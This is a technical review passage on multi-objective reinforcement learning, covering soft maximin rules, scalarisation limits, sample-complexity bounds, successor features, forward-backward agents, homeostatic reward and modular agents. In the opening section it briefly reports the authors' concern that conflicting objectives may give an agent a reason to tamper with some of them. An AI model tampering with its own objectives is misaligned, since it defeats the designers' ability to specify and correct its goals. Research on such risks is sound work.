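Judging an outcome by its worse entry is a simple case of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. It appeals to some safety researchers because it stops an agent from accepting a disaster on one objective in exchange for a large gain on another. They start from the low-impact agent, which has one objective for doing its job and a second for leaving everything else as it was. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert want to extend this to many objectives that limit one another. For example, an agent told only to make people happy might keep them in a comfortable cage, but an objective for human autonomy would count heavily against that.

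The argument draws on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. If no single measure can dominate, an agent has less reason to push any of them so far that it stops being useful. This should help if the measures fail in different circumstances, but adding more achieves little if they all miss the same thing.

Strict maximin is hard to live with, because an agent with dozens of objectives will find that almost any action makes at least one of them slightly worse, and doing nothing wins. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, proposed gentler rules in 2021. Their most successful one transforms each objective's estimated value x before adding the results together:

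$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Each additional unit of gain counts for less than the one before, and each additional unit of loss counts for more. If an action raises performance by 3 units and lowers safety by 2, the plain sum is +1, which favors acting. The transformed sum is about 1.4 − 6.4 = −5, so the agent does not act. If safety falls by only half a unit, the transformed sum is about +0.7 and the agent acts. It can therefore accept a small harm for a large enough gain, which strict maximin would forbid.

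Smith and colleagues tested the soft rule in four small grid worlds against a threshold rule, which first secures a set level of safety and only then pursues the task. The two rules did about equally well after training but differed in the mistakes they made while learning. In one world, the agent delivers bottles and may drop and break one on the way. There the soft rule averaged 5.57 points during training and the threshold rule 2.55. In a world where the agent has doors to close behind it, the soft rule did slightly worse. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety reward by 100, the soft rule's score with the bottles fell to −4.33, against −0.21 for the threshold rule. The soft rule's exponentials make it very sensitive to the units used to measure harm. This test of an alternative to weighted sums still relied on a fixed weighted sum to compute the points, with one unit of safety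 worth 10 to 50 units of performance.

Smith and colleagues admit that they have not solved how to choose units or decide what counts as zero on each scale. They also say that more objectives may make an agent harder to predict, and that conflicting objectives may give it a reason to tamper with some of them. In a comment on their review, one reader suggested that the approach was single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. Smith and colleagues replied that their agents combine the objectives when choosing an action, not while learning. The reader had already granted that separate objectives, unlike a single one, let a person inspect each value and change the rule for combining them while the agent is running.

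These advantages do not remove the main difficulty, which is that someone has to choose the objectives, their units and the rule for combining them. Keeping the rewards apart also does not give an agent mixed motivations in the strict sense, because the combining rule settles conflicts between the rewards.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

The standard problems are small. In *Deep Sea Treasure*, a submarine in a grid trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that such benchmarks often have just two or three objectives. *One Model for All* (2026), a work on language models, tested its method on more objectives using the same six-nutrient fruit tree that Yang and colleagues had used seven years earlier.

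Even at this size, scalarisation has clear limits. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a version of *Deep Sea Treasure* whose ten best compromises form a dented front, like the one with (0.4, 0.4). They trained agents with 11 weightings. Weighted sums found two of the ten compromises, the nearest treasure and the farthest. A Chebyshev rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome, can in principle find compromises inside a dent, but it found only three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps whole sets of undominated outcomes instead of scalarising them, found nine. These differences had little effect on hypervolume, since the two extreme solutions alone achieved 97% of the maximum.

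Pareto Q-learning has to store those sets for every state and action, and it could not handle Shah and Jeewa's second, larger problem, a four-room maze with three objectives. They tried 64 weightings on the maze, which yielded at most 14 distinct solutions with weighted sums and 11 with the Chebyshev rule, so most of the training runs found nothing new. The weighted sum did better this time, which suggests that the right rule depends on the shape of a front that nobody knows in advance. Someone who cares only about average results can make up for the missing solutions by mixing the extreme ones, but that doesn't work for a patient who will be treated only once.

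Simulated robots are the more demanding test, typically with objectives such as speed and energy use. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) trains on graphics processors that run thousands of simulations in parallel, and is 26 to 271 times faster than an older method on conventional processors. It trained a simulated humanoid on six objectives, including smoothness and arm swing, in about two hours, whereas an earlier system, AMOR, needed five days for seven objectives. The shorter training time does not imply that the robots needed less experience. The method relies on weighted sums, so it misses solutions in any dents in the front.

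The largest recent gains on the usual robot tasks came from better neural networks rather than new ways to handle several objectives. In *Momba*, Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026) gave an existing multi-objective algorithm a network design that had worked well for single rewards. Over seven tasks, six with two objectives and one with three, this raised the algorithm's hypervolume by about 132%, and it beat the next best method by about 35%. That method trains many separate policies, and on a four-legged robot it took 48 million steps to reach a result that the modified algorithm matched in 100,000. Štafa and colleagues blame weighted sums for the remaining gaps in some of the modified algorithm's solution sets.

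In their tests, much of the improvement came from a new critic, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of only the average. Predicting this range for all objectives jointly is difficult, so the critic predicts it only for their weighted sum. Momba still stores its rewards as vectors and can reuse them under any weights, but the part that learns from them receives one number per step.

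## What extra objectives cost in data, and what sharing saves

An agent with a vector reward gets more numbers per step than one with a scalar reward, so one might expect it to need fewer steps. But if nobody has fixed its preference weights yet, it also has more to prepare for. A theorem from November 2026 gives the worst-case price of that preparation. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, worked out how many samples an agent needs before it can serve every possible weighting of its objectives. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors, the answer is

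$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \times \min\{S, \log(em)\}$$

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The horizon H, equal to 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to consider. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The error ε is the largest allowed gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, for any starting state and any weights. There are m rewards, each between 0 and 1 per step. Logarithms are natural, and e is about 2.718. A sample is one observed transition, in which the agent chooses a state and an action and observes the next state.

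The first part of the formula is the price of a single fixed reward. Halving the error quadruples it, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand. The last factor is the surcharge for several objectives, and it is small by comparison:

| Number of rewards, m | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(em) | 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 7.9 |

The number of states caps the extra data that additional rewards require, but this cap rarely matters. In a yard with 100 positions, reaching it would take about 10⁴³ rewards.

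The formula describes how the need for data grows, but it can't predict the actual number of steps needed. The constant in Wang's upper bound is over a million, and the matching lower bound covers only very small errors, below about 0.0024 when γ is 0.9 and returns can reach 10. The setting also makes learning easier. The agent can query a simulator about any state and action, as if someone could put the robot down anywhere in the yard. The number of states is finite, the agent knows all the reward functions beforehand, and preferences can only be weighted sums.

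### Where the logarithm comes from

Since the agent knows its rewards, it only has to learn where its actions lead. Wang's procedure samples every pair of state and action equally often and builds a table of estimated transition probabilities. When someone supplies weights for the objectives, the agent computes a policy from that table without taking another sample. The objectives affect how many samples it collects, but not which ones.

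Learning with more objectives takes more samples because each weighting of the objectives is another chance for an unlucky sample to mislead the learner. There are infinitely many weightings, but most are nearly identical. Wang shows that a plain average of k rewards drawn from the list, with repeats allowed, can approximate any weighted mixture. The k required depends on the desired accuracy and the size of the environment, but not on m, the number of rewards in the list. For a yard with 100 positions and four actions, 369 draws are enough to come within 0.1 of any mixture at every step, whether the list has ten rewards or a thousand. There are at most mᵏ such averages, and the data needed to estimate N quantities accurately at once grows with log N, which here is at most k log m.

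Applying this argument directly would add a factor of about H²/ε², because greater accuracy needs a larger k. Wang avoids the extra factor by starting with a crude approximation of the requested reward and adding successively finer corrections. There are far more of the fine corrections, but they are small and so easier to estimate, and the two effects cancel.

Some growth in data requirements is unavoidable as objectives are added. Suppose one action occasionally drops the robot down a chute into one of d rooms, and each objective rewards landing in a particular set of rooms. With one objective, the robot only has to estimate its chance of landing in that set, but with an objective for each of the 2ᵈ possible sets, it has to estimate the chance for every room. The number of separate facts that m objectives can force an agent to learn therefore grows with the logarithm of m, until the number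 of states limits it.

Earlier work had suggested that extra objectives require much more data. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, considered a self-driving car whose developers cannot know how future passengers will want it to drive. The car has no simulator and must explore by driving, so their method gives it a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and considers the passengers' weights only later. The data this method needs grows in proportion to the number of objectives, until that number reaches the number of states, and they offered a proof that no method could do much better. Wang disputes that proof. If the weights have to sum to one, all the actions in its supposedly hard example are within 2ε/m of each other in value, so with two or more objectives any choice is good enough. The two results are in different units, episodes and single transitions,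 but ten objectives multiply the data needed by 3.3 in the newer result and by 10 in the earlier one.

### Knowing the objectives matters more than knowing the weights

How much data an agent needs depends on what it may have to do later. The third column below gives the data needed relative to a single reward, and the last column applies that ratio to a yard with 100 positions and ten objectives.

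| What the agent must serve | What it knows while sampling | Relative price | In the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward | That reward | 1 | 1 |
| Each of m listed rewards | The list | At most min{S, log(em)} | Up to 3.3 |
| Every mixture of the m rewards | The list, but not the weights | min{S, log(em)} | 3.3 |
| Any reward at all | Nothing | S | 100 |

An agent that must handle mixtures of objectives needs more policies than one that only handles each objective separately. An agent with the best policy for food and the best policy for water may still lack the best policy when the two are weighted equally. However, it can compute all these policies from the same table of probabilities, so it needs hardly any more data.

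In this yard, an agent that knows only the objectives needs 3.3 times as much data as one that also knows its weights in advance. The increase is much larger in the last row, where an agent that has to be ready for anything needs 30 times as much data as one that knows the ten objectives. A designer who can say roughly what might matter therefore gets most of the savings, even without knowing how much each objective will count.

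Adding objectives never makes the first task cheaper in the worst case. An agent that is ready for every mixture is also ready for each single objective, so it cannot need less data than an agent preparing for that objective alone. The saving comes with later preferences. If each new weighting required its own dataset, four would cost four units of data, against 3.3 for one dataset that covers all ten objectives and every mixture of them. Ignoring the constants, sharing wins from the fourth weighting onwards. If someone asks for only one, the shared dataset was a waste. (And if the weights are fixed in advance or come from a fixed distribution, Wu and colleagues point out, the problem is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.)

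Extra rewards might still help in one way that the theorem doesn't rule out. Wang's agent is given a complete list of states and what every reward depends on. A neural network that takes camera images or joint angles as input has to learn which features of its situation matter, and an additional reward might help it learn one of them.

### Three ways to share what an agent has learned

Practical systems cannot keep a table of every transition, so they share knowledge in other forms. **Successor features**, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, separate what a policy leads to from how much those results are valued. The designer chooses features, such as charge gained and damage suffered, and assumes that every future reward will be a weighted sum of them. For each policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature. Multiplying these totals by a new set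 of weights and adding the results gives the policy's value under the new reward.

At the robot's fork, the expected totals for charge and damage are 8 and −4 on the short path, and 7.29 and 0 on the long one. Earlier, cutting the penalty for a fall from 20 to 3 made the short path better. With separate totals, the same change only requires lowering the weight on damage from 1 to 0.15, so the robot doesn't have to cross the rubble again to learn that it should switch paths.

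An agent with several stored policies can also combine them using generalised policy improvement. In each state, it looks up what each stored policy would achieve after each possible action, then picks the action with the highest value under the new weights. It may follow one policy through the first half of the yard and another through the second, and do better than either. If the totals are accurate, the combined policy is never worse than the best stored one. It may still be far from the best possible policy, for example if all the stored policies avoid the corner of the yard where the new reward is. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) add in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that features chosen beforehand can miss something important about the environment.

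**Forward–backward representations**, from work by Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier in 2021, are an attempt to do without the chosen features. They rest on a quantity called the successor measure, which is the discounted number of times that a policy will later take a given action in a given state. When the robot sets out on the long path, its fourth step takes it onto the pad, so the entry for that step is 0.9³ = 0.729. Multiplying by the reward of 10 gives the familiar 7.29. Someone who knew all the entries could work out the policy's value under any reward whatever. Unfortunately, a yard with 100 positions and four actions has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries for every policy, so the method compresses them:

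1. A "forward" network turns the current state, an action and a code z into a list of numbers. The code identifies a policy.
2. A "backward" network turns each possible later state and action into a list of the same length.
3. Training adjusts both networks until multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the successor measure. The agent checks this against its own experience: the visits expected from here should equal the present visit plus the discounted visits expected from the next state. No reward enters at this stage.
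4. When a reward finally arrives, the agent takes a batch of stored steps, multiplies the backward list for each by the reward for that step, and averages the results. The average is the code z for the new task.
5. In each state, the agent multiplies the forward list for every action by z in the same way, and takes the action with the highest total.

If the networks are accurate, the agent can pursue a new goal immediately. Someone still has to supply rewards for the stored steps, which is easy with a formula but laborious for a human judge.

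**Auxiliary tasks** are a looser form of sharing. The agent has one network whose early layers feed several outputs. One output estimates the value that the agent acts on. The others make predictions that are needed only for training, such as whether the bump sensor will fire in the next few steps, so the designer can remove these outputs afterward. Training adjusts the shared layers to reduce the errors of all the outputs, so the network can learn from the extra predictions at every step, even while the main reward stays at zero. If bumps turn out to matter for the main task, the shared layers already respond to what causes them. But an irrelevant prediction takes up capacity that the main task could have used.

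### MORL-FB

Multi-objective learning looks easy for a forward–backward agent, since an agent that can handle any reward can also handle a weighted sum of rewards. Chen and colleagues tested an unmodified forward–backward agent on six simulated robot tasks with two to five objectives, such as speed along two axes and low energy use. They compared it with nine multi-objective methods and with MORL-FB, their modified version of the agent. Every method had 3 million steps. The table gives the total reward averaged over random weightings of the objectives.

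| Task (number of objectives) | Plain forward–backward | Best of the nine other methods | MORL-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (2) | 1,260 | 6,850 | 7,690 |
| Walker (2) | 290 | 1,920 | 1,870 |
| Hopper (3) | 10 | 1,820 | 2,360 |
| Ant (3) | 10 | 1,810 | 3,430 |
| Humanoid (2) | 244 | 451 | 813 |
| Humanoid (5) | 550 | 720 | 1,110 |

The plain version learned almost nothing useful on two tasks and was far behind on most of the others. It trains on random codes, few of which correspond to anything like a mixture of speed and energy. This is roughly what we would expect from the last row of Wang's comparison, since preparing for every reward takes much more data than preparing for a known few.

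MORL-FB has the agent practise on more relevant tasks. At the start of each round, it draws random preference weights and computes the code for the resulting weighted reward from a batch of stored steps. Because the batch is only a sample, the code differs a little each time, so the agent also practises on tasks close to the ones it will face. Chen and colleagues regard these neighbouring tasks as auxiliary tasks, and they also added a training signal that compares the agent's value estimates with the weighted rewards it received.

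Both changes mattered. On the ant task, the score fell from 3,430 to 1,230 when the agent drew its codes at random, and to −1,010 without the signal from real rewards. In a separate run, removing the reward-free part of the training lowered the score from 3,930 to 1,370. That drop doesn't establish that learning about other tasks helps, because the backward network learns where actions lead from this part of the training. Removing it damages MORL-FB itself, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary agent with no auxiliary tasks would perform.

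On most tasks, MORL-FB scored higher after 1.5 million training steps than the other methods did after 3 million. It also coped well with training on only a few weightings of the objectives. When Chen and colleagues trained it only on the pure objectives and on equal weights, its score on the ant task fell by 9%, compared with 73% for Q-Pensieve, the strongest other method on that task. A hopper trained only on speed and energy scored 1,770 when jump height was added at test time, compared with 20 for the plain version. That was three-quarters of its score after training on all three objectives. In the much smaller environments of *Deep Sea Treasure* and *Fruit Tree*, Yang and colleagues' envelope update scored slightly higher on average.

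For the walker, Chen and colleagues trained 21 ordinary single-reward agents, one for each of 21 weightings, at 3 million steps apiece. MORL-FB matched or beat them with 3 million steps in total, against their 63 million. This 21-fold saving reflects the number of weightings they chose, and would have been 42-fold with 42 weightings if MORL-FB still matched the single-reward agents. Someone who wanted only one weighting could have trained one ordinary agent for the same 3 million steps. The comparison does suggest that MORL-FB needed almost no extra data for the other 20 weightings, at least on this task, where neighbouring weightings call for similar ways of walking.

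### When sharing gets in the way

Other objectives can conflict more sharply, and then experience gathered for one is of little use for another. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, measure this with an objective conflict coefficient, Γ. They assume that mixtures of K basic policies can reproduce the best behaviour for every weighting. For each basic policy, they record how often it takes each action in each state, and compare this with the average over all K:

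$$\Gamma = \max_k \sum_{s,a} \frac{(d_k(s,a) - \bar d(s,a))^2}{\bar d(s,a)}$$

Here d_k is the frequency for policy k and d̄ is the average. The full definition also takes the maximum over the steps of an episode. If one policy suits every weighting, Γ is zero. If two policies each keep to their own half of the yard, a visit that one policy always makes has an average frequency of 0.5, so Γ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The largest possible value is K − 1.

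Zhang and colleagues prove that the total reward an agent loses while learning grows at most in proportion to √((1 + Γ)T), where T is the number of episodes, along with a factor for how hard the environment is to explore. To bring the average loss per episode down to a given level, the agent then needs a number of episodes proportional to 1 + Γ. Ten policies that never overlap need ten times as many episodes as one, about what ten separate agents would use, while ten that overlap completely need only as many as one. How much sharing saves therefore depends more on whether the agent visits the same places when pursuing its objectives than on how many objectives it has.

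Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train a handful of policies, each on only part of the data. After each run, the algorithm calculates how much weighted reward each policy's own choices would have earned in the states the agent visited, and assigns the run to the policy with the highest score. In a small test world with two goals, the reward saved by this routing rose from 0 to 5.8 and then 36 as the goals moved further apart and Γ rose from 0 to 0.74 and then 1. On ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, routing succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 82% for the best existing method. The same number of policies with randomly assigned runs succeeded only 81.3% of the time, so having several policies was not enough on its own.

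### How much comes from the objectives themselves

A multi-objective system may learn quickly for reasons unrelated to its objectives. The clearest example is Momba, the modernised agent from the previous section, whose improvements all came from research on single rewards. With 1 million steps, it beat the runner-up on six of seven tasks, though the runner-up used between 12 million and 120 million.

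Štafa and colleagues tested these improvements separately. Enlarging the old network while keeping its old critic helped very little. Giving the old network the new critic worked at least as well as giving the new network the old critic. Just over half the benefit from three ways of rescaling numbers inside the agent came from rescaling its observations. Momba also draws its practice weights at random, while GPI-LS selects the weights most likely to help. Yet when both made a similar number of updates per step, Momba was ahead after 200,000 steps.

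One of their comparisons bears directly on whether separate rewards make learning faster. They compared a version of Momba that has a separate critic output for each objective with the standard version, whose critic receives only the weighted sum. The two performed almost identically. The detail lost by summing, as with the robot whose total reward was the same on Monday and Tuesday, made no visible difference on these tasks. The test was mild, though, because it involved only two or three objectives and even the standard critic was trained on the rewards under many different weightings.

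MORL-FB's gains are harder to attribute because it differs from the methods it was compared with in its network, practice tasks and training signals, and the 21 single-reward agents also used a different learning algorithm. A cleaner test would use the same network and the same fixed objective weights for two agents, train one on the weighted sum alone and the other with additional objectives, and count the steps each needs to reach the same score on that sum. Wang's theorem rules out a saving in the worst case, when the states and rewards are already known. If the network still has to learn which features matter, the second agent could well need fewer steps, and the difference would show how much of the saving comes from the additional objectives.

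## Drives that rise and fall with need

In the comparisons so far, a designer or user chose the preference weights, but an animal's weights shift several times a day with the state of its body.

### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, compute reward from the body's needs. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each quantity is an internal variable hᵢ with an ideal level hᵢ*, called its set point. The imbalance D measures how far the whole body is from its set points (the theory's own name for D is the drive function), and the reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the imbalance:

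$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

H is the list of current levels, and the exponents n and m shape D. If both are 2, D is the straight-line distance.

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 3 short of water, an imbalance of 5. A meal of 4 units leaves only the thirst, an imbalance of 3, so the reward is 2. A second identical meal puts the animal 4 units over its set point for food. The imbalance returns to 5, and the reward is −2. If the animal had not been thirsty, the reward for the first meal would have been 4.

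With these exponents, a unit of food is equally rewarding to a slightly hungry animal and a starving one, provided neither has other needs. Keramati and Gutkin therefore prefer n larger than m and both above 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal 4 units short of food gets a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 from its first unit, while an animal 1 unit short gets only 1.

Rewards defined in this way have a useful property. With a discount factor γ below 1, the return works out as

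$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The animal cannot change its starting imbalance, so when future rewards are discounted, it can collect more reward only by keeping later imbalances small, especially the ones that come soonest. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting imbalance minus the final one. An animal could then starve for a week without reducing its total reward, as long as it ate at the end. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason for animals to discount future rewards.

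An agent that maximises this return can also learn to act before an imbalance occurs. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing. They also learned to warm up at the cue, because starting early kept the later imbalance small.

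The formula for D settles every conflict between food and water in advance, so this agent does not have mixed motivations in the strict sense. The agent also learns a single value function, which becomes a problem when it has a need it has never had before.

### Salt-deprived rats and the Reward Bases model

In one experiment, rats learned that one lever came with a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth and another with a squirt of extremely salty water, which they disliked. Researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, which they had never experienced. The rats immediately began to approach the salt lever, before tasting the salt again.

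Temporal-difference learning, the update rule that passed value back along the robot's path, cannot produce this behaviour. It changes an estimate only after a reward arrives, and every reward at the salt lever had been bad. The agent would keep avoiding the lever until it happened to taste the salt while low on it. Even if its state included the body's salt level, the agent would still have to learn what salt is worth when that level is low, and the rats had never been low on salt before.

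Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a small change. The agent learns a separate value function Vᵢ for each type of reward, using the ordinary update rule, and combines them only when it needs to judge a situation:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

The weight mᵢ is the current need for reward type i. It can be proportional to the set point minus the current level, which makes it negative when the body has too much.

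Suppose the rat has learned that the sugar lever predicts 1 unit of sugar and the salt lever 1 unit of salt. Normally, sugar has a weight of 1 and salt a weight of −2, so the levers are worth 1 and −2 and the rat prefers sugar. After the injection, the weight on salt rises to 3. The salt lever is now worth 3, so the rat prefers salt, although what it has learned about the levers hasn't changed. This is the same arithmetic as in successor features, with types of reward as the features.

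The rats' behaviour rules out plain temporal-difference learning, but Reward Bases is not the only remaining explanation. A rat with a world model could reason that the lever brings salt and that salt is now good. Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals may also plan in this way. They argue for a simpler mechanism because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs, and because in mammals the adjustment appears to involve the basal ganglia, an evolutionarily old set of structures deep in the brain.

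Salt must also be on the model's list of reward types from the start. Without it, the agent would behave like the temporal-difference learner. The animal must also learn about salt while it has no use for it, and such learning does not always happen. Fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it more often than fish that first encountered it when full. To account for findings like this, Millidge and colleagues let need control learning as well as choice, which in effect multiplies the learning rate by mᵢ². The rats would still learn about salt, because the square of their weight, −2, is positive. But an animal whose need for something is exactly zero would learn nothing about where to find it, and would have no stored value to use when the need returned.

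### Where the sum is exact

Millidge and colleagues show that the weighted sum equals the true value of the behaviour the agent was following when it learned its stored values. This is narrower than their claim that the agent can instantly work out the optimal value function for new needs, because new needs usually call for different behaviour.

An animal at a junction can go left to a clearing or right to a puddle with 6 units of water. The clearing has a fruit tree with 10 units of food and a spring with 10 units of water, but the animal has time for only one of them. It learned its values while hungry, when it always went to the tree, so its stored (food, water) values are (10, 0) for left and (0, 6) for right. When it becomes thirsty and is no longer hungry, those stored values make left worth 0 and right worth 6, so it goes to the puddle and misses the spring's 10 units.

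The animal would still make the wrong choice if it had learned by wandering at random. Picking the tree or the spring by chance, it would store (5, 5) for the left turn, and when thirsty it would still prefer the puddle, by 6 to 5. Both sets of values are accurate as long as the animal keeps behaving as it did when it learned them. To choose correctly, it needs either new experience while thirsty or a stored policy for each need, so that it can use the thirst policy's value of (0, 10) for the left turn. The rats did not have this problem because the salt arrived whatever they did.

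Millidge and colleagues tested their agent in a simulated room of 36 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at any time. When the valuable object changed, the agent adapted much faster than a temporal-difference learner but still needed some retraining. They attributed the retraining to rough estimates from limited experience. Values learned on the way to the previous object may be another cause. The agent did about as well as one that stores how often it expects to visit every square from every other, but stored only 108 numbers instead of 1,296.

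### Nineteen neurons

If brains work this way, different dopamine neurons should track different types of reward, because each value function needs its own error signal. Millidge and colleagues found only one published data set that could test this for cues that predict different rewards. It covers 19 neurons from one monkey, recorded while the animal looked at five images that each predicted a certain amount of juice or banana.

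Seven of the 19 neurons responded to value differently depending on whether the reward was juice or banana. At the threshold used, about one would do so by chance, and the count never reached seven in 1,000 random reshufflings of the trials. The neurons' responses to the largest juice reward were also uncorrelated with their responses to the largest banana reward. The monkey liked these two rewards best, so a single shared signal should have produced a positive correlation.

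However, all 19 neurons also responded to overall value, and most carried a mixture of the two types. This is evidence against the simplest version of the model, in which each neuron serves one need, although a simulated network could still learn the right separate values from mixed signals. Millidge and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and data from one monkey aren't enough to tell whether other animals have the same arrangement, let alone whether it helps them learn from less data.

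### Modules that vote

Separate value functions can also belong to separate learners, or modules, that share a body. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each module its own reward and had it output a Q-value for every available action, which estimates the module's future reward if the agent takes that action. An arbitrator adds the modules' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Because the modules output values rather than only a preferred action, the arbitrator can find a compromise. If the hunger module gives left, middle and right the values 10, 8 and 0, and the thirst module gives them 0, 8 and 10, the arbitrator picks the middle, with a total of 16, though neither module rates it highest.

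The difficulty lies in what each module assumes about later steps. It can assume that it will choose the next action itself, or that the arbitrator will:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a} Q_i(s', a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a^*), \quad a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s', a)$$

Here yᵢ is the target that module i moves its estimate towards. Russell and Zimdars showed that modules reach the best overall policy when they learn from the actions the whole agent takes, but not when each learns as if it alone were in control. According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), the influential Hybrid Reward Architecture used the left-hand rule, and a later design called RD² used the right-hand rule.

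*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how the left-hand rule can fail. Suppose an agent can eat for a reward of 3, drink for a reward of 2, or wait, and eating or drinking ends the run. With γ at 0.9, the hunger module values waiting at 2.7 because it expects to eat on the next step, and the thirst module values it at 1.8 because it expects to drink. Waiting therefore scores 4.5 in total, compared with 3 for eating. This is true at every step, so the agent never eats or drinks. Adding some randomness does not help, because the options are not tied.

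The same thing happened in a maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts. With γ at 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. Laroche and colleagues compared three remedies:

| Remedy | Result in the maze | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower γ to 0.4 | Close to the best possible play | Overlooks distant fruit when rewards are noisy |
| Assume that later actions are random | Collects most of the fruit | Too timid near ghosts, so it rarely finishes |
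| Assume that the arbitrator chooses | Close to the best possible play, even with noise | No guarantee of settling if modules see only part of the state |

The last row involves a trade-off, because modules save data mainly by each observing only part of the state. A module that tracks one fruit, for example, can ignore the others.

### Splitting one reward to learn faster

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) uses this saving for an agent with only one goal, scoring points in the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. It splits the score into a separate reward for each pellet, fruit and ghost. The full game has around 10⁷⁷ possible states, but finding the way to one spot in the maze involves only about a thousand. The agent learned nearly 1,800 small value functions and averaged 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for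 the best earlier program. It trained on about 150 million frames, whereas a standard agent given the same information about the objects on screen scored 2,423 after 800 million frames.

That large saving in game steps depended partly on human effort. The designers extracted the position of every object, gave the agent each object's point value and added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. They also had to correct an imbalance between the modules' votes. As the agent improved, its score began to fall, because near the end of a level the few remaining pellets could not outweigh the combined ghost penalties. The designers fixed this by rescaling the pellet values and cutting the ghost penalty to 10.

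A small experiment by Laroche and colleagues suggests why splitting helps when data is scarce. They trained networks to predict the value of positions on a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, using 1,000 examples labelled with the correct values. Some networks learned the true value of the best route through all the fruits, and others learned a cruder sum of the values each fruit would have if it were the only one. The true value leads to better play when it is known perfectly, but after 1,000 examples the crude sum did better, and learning its parts separately did better still. An agent with modest data may gain from a slightly wrong value function that is easy to learn. Momba, the modernised multi-objective agent described earlier, gained nothing from separate outputs, but it had only two or three objectives.

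### One module for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) combined voting modules with set points. Their agent lived in a small grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It saw only the nine squares around it. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, drained a little at every step and had a set point of 5. It had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

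One version used a single network, rewarded for reducing the overall imbalance. The modular version had a network for each of the four needs, rewarded only for correcting that need's level, and an arbitrator that added up the networks' Q-values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. The modular agent reached stable levels sooner than the single network, which overshot its set points.

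More surprisingly, the modular agent did as well as the best single network, or better, with almost no initial phase of random exploration. The single network did better the longer it acted largely at random at the start, up to 10,000 steps. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need provides exploration for the others. When thirst determines the action, the agent goes to places the hunger module would not have chosen, and the hunger module learns about them. Having several motives would therefore save data, since the single network could spend a third of its life on random moves.

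In another test, they fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, and the single network lost control of them without a clear recovery. But the two versions did not have equivalent rewards. Dulberg and colleagues used the exponents n = 4 and m = 2. With one level stuck 15 units above its set point, correcting another level that is 1 unit off earns the single network

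$$\sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.002,$$

while the module for that need still earns 1. The stuck need almost wipes out the single network's reward for looking after the rest. Some of the modular agent's robustness may therefore come from adding up the needs in a different way, and a single network rewarded with the plain sum of the four modules' rewards might share it.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same team, extended the comparison to a variety of environments, including ones that change over time. The modular agents again explored without being told to, and they coped better than single networks as the number of needs grew. The team attributes their advantage to this exploration and to more efficient internal representations, though the more efficient representations might not depend on having several motives.

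### Wiring without extra motives

Dividing a network into modules can speed learning even with only one reward. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) trained agents on a task that monkeys had also learned. A target appears on the ground for 0.3 seconds, and the agent is rewarded only if it steers to the remembered spot and stops within 65 centimetres of it.

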